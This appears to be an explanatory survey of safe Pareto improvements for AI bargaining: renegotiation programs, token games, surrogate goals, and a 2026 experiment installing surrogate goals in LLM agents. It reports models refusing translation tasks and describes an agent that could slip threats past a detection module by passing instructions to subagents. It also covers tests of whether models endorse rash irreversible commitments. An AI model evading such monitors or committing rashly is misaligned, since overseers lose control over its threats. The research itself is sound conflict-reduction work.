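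The paper argues that the agents don't need a further negotiation to choose the selection rule, because an agent facing an unfavourable rule can narrow its set to the outcomes it would have got under another rule. The agents still have to settle on one rule, but this is more like choosing a common programming language than dividing a prize.

With these pieces in place, the paper's main theorem guarantees each agent at least the payoff of its least preferred efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The Pareto meet minimum is the list of these minimum payoffs, one for each agent.

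*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates the guarantee with two nations dividing a territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that costs each nation 50. Every peaceful split is efficient, and the worst one for either nation leaves it with 0. The theorem therefore guarantees each nation at least 0, which is what it would get by peacefully handing over the whole territory. If two nuclear powers would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the theorem implies that they avoid annihilation.

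The guarantee also applies to the Chicken table in the first section. The table's efficient outcomes give the drivers 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, so each driver is guaranteed at least 1. Without renegotiation, two drivers who Dare get −9 each.

### Why the fallback is no better than giving way

Both drivers would prefer a fallback of 3 each, but if Alice offers this whenever they both Dare, she rewards Bob for refusing to give way. When he expects her to Dare, he gets 3 by Daring and only 1 by Swerving. A fallback that gives him 1 removes that reward, because he could get 1 by Swerving.

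In the general construction, each agent likewise adds fallbacks that may be very good for itself but give its counterpart no more than the counterpart's guaranteed minimum, or what the counterpart would have had anyway if that is higher. When both agents do this after a clash, their sets meet at the Pareto meet minimum.

This can require some deliberate waste. No single pair of actions in the Chicken table gives each driver a payoff of 1. The drivers could average 1 each by using a shared random draw that makes them both Swerve five times in six and both Dare otherwise. The theorem assumes that agents can use such draws, or have a continuous range of actions, so that suitable fallbacks exist. Real agents would want a less dangerous way to make the fallback unattractive.

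The theorem sets a minimum outcome, and agents may do no better. In the territorial example, if each nation believes the other will almost certainly offer it everything as a fallback, each accepts nothing less and both end up with 0. Further rounds of talks don't necessarily help. The paper constructs a case in which the agents make progress in every round but finish only slightly above the minimum, because each expects the other to concede a lot at the end and offers very little until then.

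### What the result assumes

The theorem applies to agents that commit simultaneously, without influencing each other's choices. Each agent must also either believe that its own choice is almost no evidence of what the other will choose, or ignore that evidence. Two AI systems with similar training might not meet this condition, since each could treat its own decision as evidence of the other's.

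An agent that can broadcast its commitment first may hope to change what its counterpart does. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but says this needs checking. He also suggests, more speculatively, that advanced systems could respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment as well as the commitment itself.

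The second group of assumptions concerns what agents believe about counterparts that opt out. A must not expect its own willingness to renegotiate to make B bargain harder. DiGiovanni defends this assumption by arguing that A can withhold the fallback from anyone who bargains harder for that reason. B would then lose the protection that made bargaining harder look safe.

This defence works less well if agents judge each other crudely. B may avoid studying A's program in detail for fear that A will exploit its response. B might instead check only whether A uses SPIs, and press harder if A does. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 post on why an agent might opt out, which includes signalling aggressiveness as one of three obstacles, alongside higher demands and the selection problem.

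Third, agents need to verify each other's counterfactual behaviour, or what each program would have done against a different program. In the server example, A can read B's code and see that B demands 80% whether or not A renegotiates. If A couldn't check this, it might suspect that B would have asked for less had A not offered a fallback.

Such checks are much easier for a short program than for a large neural network. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what an agent's principal cares about, might be easier to verify because others would only need to confirm the change of goal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead study agents that achieve SPIs through promises others can check afterwards.

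The model also assumes that every agent knows the others' payoffs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé expect that the approach can be extended to agents with private information.

### A flaw in the second algorithm

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a problem with the algorithm that uses sets of fallbacks. The algorithm offers the guaranteed minimum to any counterpart running the same kind of program, no matter how aggressively that counterpart renegotiates.

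This could go wrong in the meeting example. Suppose the second assistant would have accepted Slot 1 as a fallback, giving its own principal 1 and the first principal 3, because it feared ending up with 0. Once it sees that the first assistant will always offer a result worth 1 to each principal, it no longer risks getting 0, so it can reject Slot 1 and hold out for its own favourite. If that fails, its principal still gets 1, but the first principal gets 1 instead of 3.

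The proof assumes that the second assistant would not respond this way, but the algorithm gives it a reason to. DiGiovanni proposes fixing this by making the offer conditional, so that the first assistant would add the minimum only if the second had not narrowed its own set in response. *Update for readers*, the July 2026 revision of the plain-language account of the theorem, includes a comment that calls this repair promising but uncertain. The revision also calls the assumptions about beliefs "arguably strong", where the earlier version called them "mild".

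The flaw weakens the argument that self-interested agents would reach the guaranteed minimum without first agreeing on a fallback. It doesn't affect the simple renegotiation program in the 50% and 80% example, which either matches a single fallback or does nothing.

### Higher demands in anticipation of a fallback

Even a sound SPI could encourage agents to demand more. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard: people take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. The Chicken table shows how much it could matter. If both drivers expect a fallback of 1 after a clash, the payoffs to Bob become:

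| Bob's action | Alice Swerves | Alice Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 5 | 1 |
| **Swerve** | 3 | 1 |

With the fallback, each driver does at least as well by Daring as by Swerving, whatever the other does. If both Dare, each gets 1. Without the fallback, two cautious drivers might both have Swerved and got 3 each. The SPI improved the result of the strategies they chose from −9 to 1, but the prospect of using it led them to choose worse strategies. The definition of an SPI allows this because it only compares f(p) with p and doesn't cover how the agents chose p.

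A counterpart that foresees this may refuse to take part unless it has some assurance that taking part won't lead to higher demands. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that could provide this assurance. Their names and definitions are provisional.

Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demand as it would have made if its counterpart had not participated in the SPI. The argument for it is that if B joins an SPI with such an agent, B's bargaining position is no worse than if it had refused.

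Foreknowledge independence means that the agent makes the same demand it would have made if it had already known, when choosing, that the counterpart would not participate.

Suppose A demands 60% whether or not B participates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that B would stay out. A satisfies participation independence, because B's actual decision doesn't change its demand. But A violates foreknowledge independence, because it chose 60% in the hope that a fallback would protect it.

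The difference matters most if B stays out. If B demands 45%, a demand of 50% from A would have left room for a deal. If A demands 60% instead, their demands add up to 105%, and no fallback softens the conflict. A developer that gave its system an SPI to reduce the danger of conflict would have made this conflict more likely.

In the simultaneous setting that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study, participation independence holds almost automatically. A chooses its program without seeing B's, so B's actual choice cannot affect A's demand, and a renegotiation program makes the same demand in both branches. But A's expectations about B can still affect that demand. Macé and colleagues describe unpublished work on agents that move in sequence, where the strategy itself must include this condition. Each agent uses the program it would have used if the others had been unwilling to renegotiate, and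 renegotiates only with agents that do the same. The argument for this strategy needs stronger assumptions about beliefs.

DiGiovanni is less certain that agents need foreknowledge independence, though some researchers think it important. It would be harder to verify, because B can see 60% in both branches of A's code but may not be able to tell from the code why A chose that number. The decision could also date back many years. Oesterheld worries that someone who expects to rely on a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train their AI systems.

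### What the server does and what it leaves to the agents

The server in DiGiovanni's example has one stated task, which is to receive both programs at the same time. The theory suggests a fuller division of work:

| Server | Agents |
|---|---|
| Keep each program sealed until both have arrived | Decide whether to take part |
| Let each program read the other | Choose a demand and acceptable fallbacks |
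| Run the programs and report the result | Agree beforehand on a program format and a selection rule |
| Preserve a record that both sides can check | Carry out the result |

Sealing the programs deals with one difficulty from the first section, where Alice could punish Bob for reading her program before committing to his own. Neither agent can now read the other's program before submitting its own. This works only if the server doesn't leak a program early and the agents have no other way to show each other their programs.

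The server would also need a time limit, because programs that simulate each other can run forever. The theory assumes that they all stop. With a limit, the server would need a rule for programs that run out of time, and an agent might try to exploit that rule.

Like the commitment register, this server applies fixed rules and doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. The programs don't have to be ordinary software. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé suggest that countries negotiating over climate policy could write bills whose terms depend on those of other countries' bills.

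Like the register, the server also cannot enforce a result in the outside world. If B has already connected the doomsday device to a sensor that sets it off when talks fail, an instruction to attempt takeover without the device will not stop it from going off. The agents would need a way to put the device under the program's control before they submitted anything.

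## Token games that lower the cost of conflict without choosing a fair split

Renegotiation programs require each side to read the other's code and work out what it would have done in other circumstances. Token games require much less, because neither player has to know how the other chose its move. The players first agree on a set of symbolic moves and on the real actions that will follow each combination. Each player then writes down a move in private, both reveal their moves together, and the agreement binds them to take the corresponding actions. An observer can check afterwards whether both did so.

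Oesterheld and Conitzer used token games in 2022 but also let the players give their delegates new goals. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld do without the new goals, so the original parties can play for themselves with their existing interests.

### Chicken with an extra action

The main example in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* is the Chicken game from the first section, with the extra action restored. Player 2 can Concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing, whatever Player 1 does. Player 2 always does better by Swerving, so a rational Player 2 never Concedes. But Concede produces a total of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this surplus to build a token game that improves on the original:

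| Token moves (Player 1, Player 2) | What the players must really do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | Hold a lottery: both Dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both Swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | Player 2 Concedes and Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | Player 2 Concedes and Player 1 pays 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | Player 2 Concedes and Player 1 pays 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

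Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. The lottery must give each player −2 on average. If both really Dare with probability q, each expects −9q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 12q, which equals −2 when q is 5/12.

If a player believes the other will choose Token Dare with probability p, Token Dare has an expected payoff of 5 − 7p and Token Swerve has one of 4 − p. Daring is better when p is below 1/6, the same threshold as in the original game. The two overconfident drivers from the first section, who each thought the other had a 10% chance of Daring, therefore still both Dare, but they now get −2 on average instead of −9.

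A driver who expected to win the original game still gets 5, so the token game avoids the objection that ruled out the coin toss. It also avoids the moral hazard of the previous section's fallback, which improved the result of a clash without changing the payoffs from Swerving. In the token game, a player who Swerves while the other Dares gets 3 instead of 1, so Daring is no more tempting than before.

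When both players write "Dare", they still crash five times in twelve. Players also still have a reason to race to commit, because one who visibly binds itself to write "Dare" before the other does can still expect a payoff of 5. If both bind themselves at the same moment, they still clash, but they can expect to lose less than they would without the tokens.

### What a mediator would have to do

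A mediator would collect the moves, keep them sealed until both had arrived and then reveal them simultaneously. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that the players could do this part themselves, using slips of paper or a cryptographic commitment scheme like the one on the commitment register. The lottery needs a source of randomness that both players can observe and neither can influence, such as a public coin toss or its cryptographic equivalent.

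Enforcing the result is harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest using reputation or legal contracts. A mediator could also take a deposit from Player 1 and release 3 units of it to Player 2 once Player 2 has Conceded. But if the lottery calls for a crash, the mediator has to hold both players to an outcome they would both like to cancel. Suppose they expect it to relent and let them Swerve. Token Dare then gives 3 against Token Dare and 5 against Token Swerve, while Token Swerve gives 3 and 4. Token Dare never does worse than Token Swerve, so the new game no longer resembles Chicken. To prevent this, the mediator would need both the power and the will to enforce a crash against both players' wishes.

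### Would players treat the two games alike?

Two games are isomorphic if we can match each player's actions in one game one-to-one with their actions in the other so that every payoff v becomes mv + b. Here m must be positive, and both m and b can differ between players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players never choose a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. They also assume that players treat isomorphic games alike, so a player who would have Dared in the original game chooses Token Dare in the token game. Given both assumptions, the players can know that the token game is at least as good for each of them without predicting how the game will go or agreeing about it.

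The second assumption is plausible for agents that maximise expected utility, because multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which gamble it prefers. It is less plausible if the players would have settled the original game by something the payoffs leave out. For example, a state with a long record of standing firm at sea may have no such record in token games, so its rival may be less inclined to Swerve. The agreed names of the tokens may help players carry over their expectations from the original game.

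### The justification gap

Even if the assumption holds, the token game has been compared only with the original game, and players who can make binding agreements have other options. Player 1 could refuse to sign anything except a deal in which Player 2 Concedes and receives 2, leaving Player 1 with 6. Player 2 might accept, since Swerving against a determined opponent would bring only 1. The token game never gives Player 1 more than 5, so a Player 1 who expects this deal to succeed will turn the token game down. But if Player 2 is holding out for a different deal, they are back in the original conflict. Oesterheld described this gap in the justification for SPIs.

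One reply, which DiGiovanni sets out in the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is to look for a change that improves every strategy the agents might use, including ones like holding out for 6. Renegotiation programs aim to do this, but they again require verifying what a program would have done, which token games were meant to avoid. They also bring back the assumptions about beliefs discussed in the previous section.

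Oesterheld also suggests "decision factorization", which means making decisions separately and in a fixed order. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda quotes his view that an agent that adopts a surrogate goal should do so before deciding on any other commitments. In this case, the players would sign up to the token game first and do their hard bargaining inside it. This could work for agents that haven't yet formed a plan, but a Player 1 who already has the better deal in mind would have little reason to set that deal aside.

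### Three kinds of promise that others can check

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* covers three kinds of promise whose violation an observer could detect. In the simplest, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament, a player promises not to take certain actions. In their example, Alice, a contract lawyer, negotiates with Bob, who is not one. Alice would gain by hiding loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is worse for both. If Alice can credibly rule out loopholes, Bob accepts a more flexible contract. They still face the same contest over how much each demands, but every outcome is now worth one unit more to each.

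Such promises can be hard to find. Deciding whether a game has a disarmament SPI is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Even checking a proposed disarmament is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels.

Token games are easier to search because, if lotteries are allowed, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable one exists. If each token result must instead stand for one definite real outcome, the search still takes polynomial time for any fixed number of players. This restriction gives players their promised payoffs exactly rather than on average, but fewer games have a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) under it.

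In the example for token games, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default each claims only the disputed part, because a country that alone claimed the whole seaway would face international outrage. If both send their navies, each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 2. By jointly claiming the whole seaway, the countries can get a larger total, with 8 for one and −1 for the other. A token game that uses lotteries over these joint claims, with no payments between the countries, turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so a clash gives each country −4 instead of −10.

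Ordinary Chicken, without Concede, has no such token game. No outcome in it improves on payoffs of 5 and 1, or 1 and 5, so the new payoffs must leave both 5 and 1 unchanged. A rule of the form mv + b that leaves two different values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, including the −9.

In the third kind of promise, players reveal their defaults, meaning how they would have played, and agree to act on that information. A player's default might be to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. If all players can credibly reveal their defaults, an SPI exists whenever some outcome they might have reached can be improved. In ordinary Chicken, they could replace mutual Dare with mutual Swerve and leave the other outcomes unchanged. If only one player can reveal its default, finding an SPI is NP-hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that credible revelation is a strong requirement. A player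 who foresees the replacement also has a reason to make Dare its default.

### Burning money, paying each other and selling a bet

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* adds three abilities. One is money burning, in which a player promises to destroy some of its own payoff. This can help because the token game must keep the structure of the original, and the available real outcomes may give one player more than that structure allows. In one example, a token result has to give Player 1 a payoff of 5 and Player 2 nothing. The players carry it out by taking a real outcome worth 5 to each, after which Player 2 burns all 5. Player 2 ends up as well off as in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in any two-player game where plain token games offer no SPI, burning money can only create one that benefits a single player.

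Transfers between the players do more. Suppose that in ordinary Chicken a win is worth 6 to Player 1 but still 5 to Player 2. The players can now agree that if Player 1 chooses Token Swerve and Player 2 chooses Token Dare, Player 1 will really Dare, collect the 6, and pay 4 units to Player 2. Player 1 gets 6 − 4 = 2 instead of 1. Player 2, who really Swerves, gets 1 + 4 = 5, as before. Across the game's outcomes, each of Player 1's payoffs v becomes 0.8v + 1.2, so its loss from mutual Dare falls from 9 to 6. Player 2's payoffs don't change. In symmetric Chicken even transfers fail, because every outcome except mutual Dare already has the highest possible total payoff.

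The remaining method also works there, with the help of an outside bettor. The players sell the bettor a security that pays 24 if both choose Token Dare and nothing otherwise. Whatever tokens they choose, they then really choose an outcome with a total of 6, so the cars never crash, and make payments that recreate the original payoffs. For example, if both choose Token Dare, both really Swerve and collect 3, then each pays the bettor 12, which leaves each with −9. A bettor who thinks each player will choose Token Dare with probability 1/6 values the security at 24 × 1/36, or 2/3. The players split that price and keep it whatever happens. If the bettor is right about the odds, their expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game allows.

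The arrangement is insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum and pay out when things go badly. It depends on three demanding conditions. The players must make no other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to make a clash more likely and so raise the price. The bettor, who profits from a clash, must have no influence on play. The price must also stay hidden until play is over, so that it doesn't change what the players expect of each other. For AI systems in a commitment race, early commitments are much of the problem, and the first condition assumes there are none. The model also puts no limit on what players can pay, which is reasonable if −9 represents a lost contract but not if it represents a nuclear war, because no payment could match that loss.

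### Tests on random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often these methods apply by generating 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, removed the dominated actions and searched for SPIs without outside bettors. The last column below gives the total for games in which each player could gain from some SPI.

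| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where each player could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on one outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Agree on one outcome, with transfers | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with transfers | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| Delegates with altered goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Delegates with altered goals, with transfers | 12.1% | 12.1% |

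Transfers make token games about five times as widely applicable, but 71% of the SPIs they allow can benefit only one player. The other player loses nothing by agreeing but has no reason to make an effort, and might ask for a fee that would make the deal unsafe for the player who gains. If we count only games where each player could gain, token games with transfers are only slightly more widely applicable than altered goals with transfers. Real disputes also don't have random payoffs, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how many conflicts a token game could soften.

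Players who could both gain may still disagree about which token game to use. In Chicken with Concede, they could add 1 to every payoff instead of replacing each payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. A player who expects to average more than 3 in the original game would prefer the flat bonus, while one who fears a crash would prefer the version that reduces the loss from a crash to 2. In the random games where the players' favourite SPIs differed, a player offered the other's favourite got on average only 9% of its own largest possible gain with transfers, and 15% in plain token games. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise, gave players 62% with transfers and 68% in plain token games. These figures assume that everyone knows what each SPI is worth to everyone else, but in practice that depends on how each player privately expects the original game to go.

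## An experiment in redirecting threats made to language-model agents

A principal can use a surrogate goal by changing only its own agent, whereas a token game needs both sides to agree on its rules beforehand. The principal gives the agent an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about, hoping that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters to the principal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

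In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues reported the first experiment on giving language models a surrogate goal (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*). It is the closest anyone has come to testing the mediator proposal, but it involved no mediator. The researchers tried to make models respond to one kind of threat as they would to another. They didn't test whether a model would refrain from making threats of its own or pass them to a third party.

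### How a surrogate goal works

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, so the change doesn't protect her from extortion. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she is still alive. Such spheres hardly ever occur naturally, so the new goal shouldn't affect the rest of her life.

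The experiment uses burned money instead of platinum. Suppose an AI agent acts for a business, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the business leaves the local market. An agent with the surrogate goal takes a threat to burn $100 just as seriously. Both threats would cost the rival $100 to carry out and are equally likely to work, so the rival loses nothing by threatening to burn the money instead. The business is better off because burning the money doesn't harm it.

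If the agent responds to both threats in exactly the same way, the rival also has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni's agenda suggests making the agent slightly more responsive to the surrogate threat. For example, the agent could treat a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend $101 on advertisements. Another option is to make the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if the rival has never heard of surrogate goals and threatens to run the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version with equal responses, partly because they expected it to be harder to implement.

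Baumann also wants the change to leave threats about as profitable as before. If threats became less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting surrogate goals by targeting the original goal. If threats became more profitable, threateners would make more of them.

This works only if the threatener believes that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal. A rival that thinks the agent is pretending will threaten to run the advertisements instead. Once Alice has adopted her new goal, she also has a reason to hide it, since people can only threaten the sphere if they know she cares about it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building AI systems with a surrogate goal from the start.

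### The threat scenarios and the measure of success

The researchers built 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. In the third, pointless version of each scenario, the threatener would waste money on something like baking pineapple pizzas. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them.

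Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial because they would also have ignored every surrogate threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to act rationally for their user, always give in to highly effective threats and never give in to ineffective ones. These instructions produced varied behaviour to compare, but they also partly shaped the baseline.

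For each scenario, let p₀ be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and p₁ the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. A method's score is the average of (p₁ − p₀)² across scenarios, so a perfect score is 0. A method scores badly if it makes the model give in to the surrogate threat too often or too rarely.

The researchers estimated these probabilities, usually from 20 responses per scenario. Even if both probabilities were 50%, two sets of 20 responses would differ by chance. The average squared difference would be 0.025, as large as a real gap of about 16 percentage points would produce. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so the result is correct on average but can fall slightly below zero.

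### Four methods

The first method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat $1,000 being burned exactly like $1,000 being spent on harming the user. It included examples of which threats count as surrogate threats, but no sample answers, because the right answer depends on how often each model would give in by default.

The second method was fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the simplest version, they collected GPT-3.5's reasoning and decisions about ordinary threats, then trained it to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. These responses never mentioned surrogate goals. They also trained the model to keep its usual responses to ordinary threats and to ignore pointless ones. Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than training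 it on responses from GPT-4, a more capable model.

The third method used scaffolding, meaning program code that controls what a model is asked and how its answers are used. The code prompted the model up to three times, each time in a fresh context with no memory of the other steps:

1. **Detect.** The model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money.
2. **Translate.** If it does, the model rewrites the text with an equally costly ordinary threat and changes nothing else.
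3. **Respond.** The model responds to the rewritten text, or to the original text if it found no surrogate threat.

In an example from the translation prompt, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget. In the translated version, the author instead threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

The fresh contexts matter because a model whose context reveals that the threat is a surrogate may refuse to give in, since its user is in no danger. In the third step, the model receives only what looks like an ordinary threat. If the first two steps worked perfectly, it would therefore respond with the same probabilities as it would to an ordinary threat.

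The fourth method kept the three steps but used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for translation. The researchers trained it on pairs of surrogate and ordinary threats from 71 scenarios and set aside the other 30 for testing.

### Results and side effects

Fine-tuning came closest to the desired behaviour, and the three-step method was a close second. Both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method worked well with or without the fine-tuned translator.

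The small difference between fine-tuning and the three-step method is hard to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. It may have refused because the translation step requires writing a realistic threat to harm someone. The evidence that the three-step method works better than a simple prompt is stronger, because the advantage held across the models tested.

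A surrogate goal should affect an agent only when someone makes a threat. An agent that cared about burned money in general might waste its user's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To test for this, the researchers built 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. The burning would be accidental in 950 of them and planned in the other 266, often as performance art. In each scenario, the model chooses between trying to save the money and another reasonable action. The table shows the approximate change in how often models tried to save the money.

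| Method | Approximate change |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The researchers think a change of more than 10 points would be unacceptable in most circumstances. The three-step method does well here because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers the original question as usual.

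Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and generally didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless ones. Both had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt's effects were less predictable. It made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4's scores.

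The researchers also checked whether the methods changed the models' wider attitudes, such as a desire for power, by asking the models to agree or disagree with 2,200 statements. Few answers changed, but the models refused to answer so often that only 197 statements could be compared across every model and method. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is best overall, mainly because it has the fewest side effects.

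### What the experiment leaves out

The scenarios describe threateners, but no real person or AI system chose what to threaten. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a threatener would believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, or would switch to threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

The models were also limited to giving in or refusing. A real business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third party that has no reason to care about burned money. Baumann describes a similar problem in a longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. A punch in the face hurts, but it may also knock someone out and stop them from fighting back. A surrogate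 for the punch would have to reproduce both effects.

The researchers wrote variants in which the threat is subtle or aggressive, or in which the threatener argues that burning money really matters. The published results don't use these variants, so they don't show how well the methods work against a threatener who tries to confuse or manipulate the model.

### Private information and other obstacles

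Even an agent with a perfectly installed surrogate goal may not deflect every threat. In the advertising example, the rival may already employ a marketing team that can run negative advertisements cheaply. If the business doesn't know this, it may choose a surrogate goal that the rival has no interest in threatening. The business could make the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out, but a cheaper threat would let the rival demand more.

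Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Let θₒ be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θₛ its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate goal. Only the threatener knows these values, and it threatens the surrogate goal if θₛ is higher. If an executed threat against the original goal would cost the target T, and the threatener carries out its threat with probability p, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

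p × T × P(θₛ > θₒ).

Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, the same textbook formula for a fair split as in the first section, to estimate how much more the target concedes. The expected loss is

c × E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)] / 2,

where c runs from 0 to 1 and measures how credible the threat is. In his example, both payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and θₛ is higher by μ on average. The formulas then give the following results for a fully credible threat:

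| Average advantage of the surrogate threat (μ) | Threats deflected | Expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

With each step down the table, the target gives up more than in the step before and deflects fewer additional threats. This may still be worthwhile if T is very large, as it would be in a catastrophic conflict. For smaller threats, a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any value of μ.

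A threatener could also threaten both goals at once. Bob might threaten to kill Alice and make the sphere, to make the largest threat he can, so caring more about the sphere than about her life would not necessarily protect her. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal whose stakes can grow without limit. For example, Alice might dislike larger spheres more. Bob could then increase his threat by threatening a larger sphere, without threatening her life. Threats to burn money can also be increased, as long as the threatener has more money to burn.

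Another difficulty is that people often judge what others care about from their behaviour. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that an agent whose surrogate goal never affects its ordinary decisions gives observers no evidence that it has the goal. An agent does well on the 1,216 non-threat scenarios when its surrogate goal has no such effect, so observers may find it harder to believe that a high-scoring agent has the goal. An agent could spend some resources on its surrogate goal to show that it is sincere, but it would be better to let others inspect how the agent works. Inspection might be simpler with the three-step method than with fine-tuning, because the method's instructions are in readable code and prompts.

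Threateners may not consider individual agents' goals. Someone throwing a punch assumes that the other person, like everybody else, dislikes being hit. If only one AI system had a surrogate goal, others might threaten it in the usual way out of habit. Baumann thinks a large part of the population might have to adopt the same surrogate goal before threateners took it into account, which would make this a coordination problem.

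### From translating threats to sending them to a mediator

Developers might adapt the three-step method to build a module that sends threats to a mediator. This is an inference from the method's design, and Oesterheld and colleagues neither propose nor test such a module. The module would first detect a threat, then translate it into a standard form that the mediator accepts, with the demand, the threatened action and any deadline. Finally, the agent would respond to the mediator's decision without seeing the original threat. Other messages would reach the agent unchanged, so the module might have little effect on the agent's ordinary work.

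Detecting threats would be much harder than in the experiment, where the model only had to recognise people threatening to burn their own money. A general module would have to recognise every kind of threat and distinguish it from normal bargaining, which Baumann considers quite difficult. For instance, in one example that the researchers used to generate scenarios, an airline says it will cancel a route unless an airport lowers its landing fees. The researchers classed this as a threat, but an airline might also cancel a route simply because it is unprofitable.

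The experiment dealt only with threats made against the agent or its user, but the module would also need to catch threats that the agent tries to make. An incoming threat usually arrives as a message that the module can read. An agent could make a threat in many other ways, for example by giving a subagent instructions that the module never sees. A detector that works well on messages might do little to stop an agent from committing on its own.

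### Newer models and rash commitments

Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published the results. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were also old by then, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models. More capable models may follow the simple prompt better or refuse fewer translations, so the measured differences between the methods may no longer hold. The argument for using separate contexts depends less on which model is used.

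Better general abilities may not be enough. DiGiovanni used the models available in early 2026 for research and had the informal impression that they were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when they had a lot of background material.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has started to study whether current models endorse rash commitments, a question closer to the mediator proposal. Tests planned in DiGiovanni's agenda would check whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Other tests would check whether the model looks for relevant information before a high-stakes decision when it has the time and tools. The researchers would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to subagents. They also want to see whether giving a model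 material on safe Pareto improvements leads to better decisions.

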